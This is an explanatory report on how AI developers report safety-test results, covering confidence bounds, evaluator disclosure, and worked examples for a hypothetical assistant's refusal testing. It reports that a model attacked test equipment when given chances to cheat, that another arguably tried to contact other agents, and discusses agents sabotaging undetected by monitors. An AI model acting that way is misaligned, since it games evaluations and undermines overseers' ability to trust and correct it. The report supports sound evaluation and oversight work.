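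A report combining the best practices of all three would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. None of the companies met the other seven, which include printing a sample question and stating what results would have changed the conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores do not measure compliance with it. The three scorers helped write the standard, although they invited the companies to dispute their assessments.

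Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how much a missing detail can matter. DeepMind compared Gemini only with older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the chart, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later had both models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had hidden an improvement, though OpenAI could not have mentioned the harder version because SecureBio published it only after OpenAI's report.

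### Details that could help an attacker

Publishing sample questions about weapons, or an account of how testers got past a filter, could be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to redact such details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about what it checked.

Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research: publish the material, publish it with redactions, share it only with vetted outsiders, or publish it later. For anything withheld, named reviewers sign a public note stating the kind of material and when they will reconsider. A company could abuse this by calling an embarrassing result dangerous, so Navaie lets outsiders challenge a restriction. The challenge goes to a second committee, where at least half the members must be new to the case.

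The objection also applies to only part of a report. Publishing the number of trials, the upper bound and the name of the outside checker does not show anyone how to make a poison gas. A published failure rate might encourage an attacker to keep trying, but a determined attacker would probably keep trying anyway.

### Who tested, and with what access

A report of no jailbreaks is stronger evidence of safety if the testers had a month and full access to the model than if they had a weekend and the public website. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators disclose who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

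They scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and lowest on access (0.35) and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so practice was inconsistent even within one company. As with STREAM, the scores measure only openness, so an evaluator could earn full marks on review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

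METR provides the kind of disclosure that was usually missing. It states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations and that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, so readers can judge how much that matters.

### Claims and uncertainty

Navaie's code for safety research has eight principles. Under "evidence-proportional claims", researchers match the strength of every claim to measured support, such as an interval. Under "uncertainty accounting", they keep a register of assumptions, known unknowns and possible failures, state the residual risk, and say what evidence would prove them wrong.

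The scoring for evidence-proportional claims is less strict than the principle. A paper earns full marks if it has clear metrics and baselines, enough experimental detail, and at least one robustness check suited to the claim. It could meet all of these criteria and still have the word "never" in its abstract.

Navaie applied the rubric to eight influential alignment papers, using a scale from 0 to 2. In each of four research areas, the papers averaged 1 for evidence-proportional claims and 0 for uncertainty accounting. A second person scored three of the papers, and 20 of the 24 scores matched the originals. The agreement score was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that a second person can apply the rubric, but 24 scores are too few to show much about how reliable it is. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero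 in every area, but the published averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four.

Statistical guidance mostly concerns the difference in size. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every score, adjusting it when questions come in related groups, and comparing two models question by question when both are given the same test. When a test finds no failures, Kaur recommends reporting the exact upper bound instead. The chat assistant's zero is an "observed rate" in the terms of *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which advises developers to use that phrase for test results and keep "probability" for calibrated estimates, meaning estimates that match how often things actually happen.

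Kaur's own reporting template has 22 fields. Together, the four most detailed proposals cover most of the five gaps:

| Proposal | Size | Unit | Proxy | Conditions | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Questions, runs and intervals | – | Threat, sample question, human scores | Model version, safeguards, elicitation | Whether score thresholds came first; what would change the conclusion |
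| Audit Cards | – | – | Why the test suits its purpose | Testers' access, time and funding | – |
| Navaie's code | Intervals and residual risk | – | What the result does not imply | Threat model and limits on attackers | When to rely on a claim and when to revisit it |
| Kaur's template | Exact counts and bounds | What counts as one trial | Threat the test represents | Attack method; similarity to real use | Strength of evidence required |

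None of the four explicitly requires a developer to report how many failures to expect in use. A developer could satisfy them all and still leave readers to convert failures per prompt into failures per year.

### One form for the chat assistant

The form below combines these proposals and adds the missing conversion. Its entries are based on a hypothetical case in which the chat assistant's staff built their 1,000 requests from 20 prompt templates, their automatic grader caught 16 of 20 known failures in a separate check, and they tested the assistant with the same filters customers will have.

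| Item | Entry for the chat assistant |
|---|---|
| Target | Never gives working instructions for a poison gas |
| Tolerance, with its unit | None set |
| Population of cases | Requests for such instructions that staff wrote from 20 templates; no real users' requests |
| Trials and failures | 1,000 requests; no failures found |
| Upper bound, 95% confidence | 0.3% if the requests were independent; about 4% after allowing for shared templates and grader error |
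| Attempts allowed | One per request, with no rephrasing |
| Grader error | Misses about one harmful reply in five |
| Safeguards active | Same filters as in the product |
| Expected failures in use | At most about 40,000 a year, from a million such requests |
| Decision threshold fixed beforehand | None |
| Who checked | Company staff only |

The company's original claim was short:

> Our assistant must never answer requests for poison-gas instructions. In testing, we saw no failures in 1,000 requests.

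With the form filled in, the company could write this instead:

> We want our assistant never to give working instructions for a poison gas. We sent it 1,000 requests for such instructions, once each, with the filters that customers will have, and found no harmful replies. Many of the requests were alike, and our grader misses some harmful replies, so up to 4% of such requests could still succeed (95% confidence). At a million such requests a year, that would be between zero and about 40,000 harmful replies. We did not test what happens when people rephrase a request or keep trying. We set no tolerance or launch threshold before the test, and nobody outside the company checked the result.

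The second version describes the same test but is much less flattering. Rewording can't fix the missing tolerance and threshold, because the company already knows the result and could choose numbers to fit it.

The 4% is less exact than it looks because it relies on the standard correction for shared templates, which Kaur calls an approximation. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly, but the result depends on the model chosen. With the beta-binomial model, a common choice, the bound before correcting for grader error is about 1.4% instead of 3.2%. With a model in which the assistant resists most templates completely and fails on about a fifth of the prompts from the others, that bound is about 3.1%. Both models have the same correlation, and 1,000 clean results cannot show which is right. The company should name its method and round the answer. Writing more varied requests would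 narrow the range more than refining the statistics would.

### Choosing the threshold before the next test

The empty lines in the form are most useful for planning. Suppose the company handles a million requests a year and would accept at most 100 harmful answers. That is one failure in 10,000 requests, and about 30,000 independent test requests without a failure would support a bound that low.

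A launch rule that allows no failures in 30,000 requests would often block a good product. An assistant that failed half as often as the company's limit allows would still break the rule 78% of the time. If the company tested about 195,000 requests instead, it could allow up to 12 failures and support the same bound on the failure rate, and this assistant would pass about four times in five.

How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator that considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that starts with even odds that the model is safe. To justify release, a test with no failures would have to shift those odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on half as many, that takes 915 prompts. If the unsafe model fails on 0.01% of prompts and the safe one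 again on half as many, it takes 92,097.

At one cent per trial, 195,000 trials would cost less than $2,000, though someone would also have to write the requests. A better attack can sometimes replace a larger test. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One campaign that fails to break the model then cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much.

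To estimate the 90%, testers have to run the campaign against a model they know is unsafe. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether a campaign failed because the model was strong or because the attack was weak.

### Keeping the numbers honest

A company could complete every line of the form and still mislead readers by choosing prompts that its model refuses easily, or by changing the method until the score improves. Even innocent changes make results hard to compare. The online essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how, between o1 and o3, OpenAI went from combining 64 answers per question to combining eight on a mathematics test, while Anthropic switched between averaging five and ten trials on a science test. Those tests measured capability, but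 the same problem can arise with failure rates. A developer that changes its test should run the old model on the new version and report both results.

Navaie's main defence against gaming is random checking. An outside team would reproduce or attack a randomly chosen share of the claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk and the claims that justify releasing a system, so a company could not steer checkers toward its strongest results. For the assistant, an outsider could write new requests of the kind the form describes and see whether any succeed. Researchers would also publish digital fingerprints of their files, which would reveal later changes. Navaie concedes that a rich organisation might still produce paperwork that is convincing but has little substance.

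Outside checking is also the best answer to the concern that reporting numbers creates false confidence. Reporting only "no failures" creates false confidence too, and it gives outsiders less to check.

### The correction to the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI has already had to make one correction of this kind, to the GPT-6 Astra card it published on 3 September 2026. According to the change log, OpenAI revised the alignment section on 9 September to explain that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also identified the tests it had built after training Astra, and told readers to weigh the clean results alongside Astra's remaining failures, its awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

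The revision narrows the claim but omits the numbers behind it. In the test that planted opportunities to cheat on hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the test equipment 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The text does not give the number of trials.

Readers can work out the minimum number of cases from another result in the same test. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, and a single case can round to 0.2% only if there were at least 400 in total. If those were independent trials, no attacks in 400 would put the upper bound on the attack rate at about 0.75%. If OpenAI ran each problem many times, the true uncertainty is larger. Reporting the exact count would make this estimate unnecessary.

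Anyone who read the card in its first six days saw the results without this warning. The log does at least include the date of the change and the reason for it. On 22 September OpenAI used the same log to disclose that it had misconfigured Astra's health tests and to correct the scores.

Others are building corrections into their reporting from the start. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting framework based on 52 earlier papers about evaluation practice. On the project's public site, EvalEval invites readers to flag wrong or missing numbers and records each correction.

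### Risks without a usable failure rate

No company can use repeated trials to measure how often it would lose control of an advanced AI system. Even among harms that a prompt can trigger, some are too rare to test for. Kaur calculates that 100,000 independent trials without a failure would not even halve the odds that a model fails once in 100,000 prompts rather than once in 200,000. For a harm that may be this rare, Kaur advises developers to state that tests without failures cannot establish safety, and to name the other evidence they rely on.

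METR's proposal on loss of control concerns what that other evidence could be. It divides the problem into three questions about a developer's internal use of AI:

- What do past incidents reveal about the models' aims, and could training be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment?
- Could the company's own AI agents get away with serious harm without being caught?
- How much is AI speeding up the development of more capable AI?

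None of the answers is a probability of catastrophe, but some parts of them can be measured. A company could instruct an agent to attempt sabotage in a test and count how often the monitors catch it, which would help answer the second question. The form works for that count, with the number of attempts, the upper bound and the monitors in use. It doesn't work for the whole risk, because the test doesn't measure how often an agent would attempt sabotage unprompted.

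A company can still state how much of such a risk it would accept and add that it has not tested whether it meets that limit. For example, it could write: "We would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing control of this model. No test we have run can confirm that we meet this limit. We rely on the following arguments." This would be uncomfortable to publish, but it would stop readers from mistakenly relying on a low score in an unrelated test. Outside reviewers could then concentrate on the arguments.

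### Adoption, and the effect on readers

No developer appears to have publicly committed to STREAM, although some now do some of what it recommends. For example, OpenAI's card for Astra gives score thresholds for its biological tests and 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, but it still omits the number of trials for many tests.

Company safety frameworks have changed less in this respect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

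Kaur points out that developers already have most of the missing information on file when they run a test, so reporting it would cost little. Independent checking costs more, and Navaie expects a company that pays for it to fall behind competitors that don't. Navaie proposes that conferences require the checks before accepting safety papers, that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and that regulators write the requirements into existing rules.

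There is little evidence on whether better reports lead to better judgments. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports to see whether they applied the criteria consistently. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts. Neither group set out to measure whether the extra information helps readers estimate risks more accurately. Navaie describes the eight-principle code as "not a validated intervention".

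CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, partly inspired STREAM and has a longer record. A 2012 Cochrane review compared trials in journals that endorsed the checklist with trials in journals that did not. Reports in the endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. The reviewers measured what the reports contained, not whether doctors interpreted them correctly.
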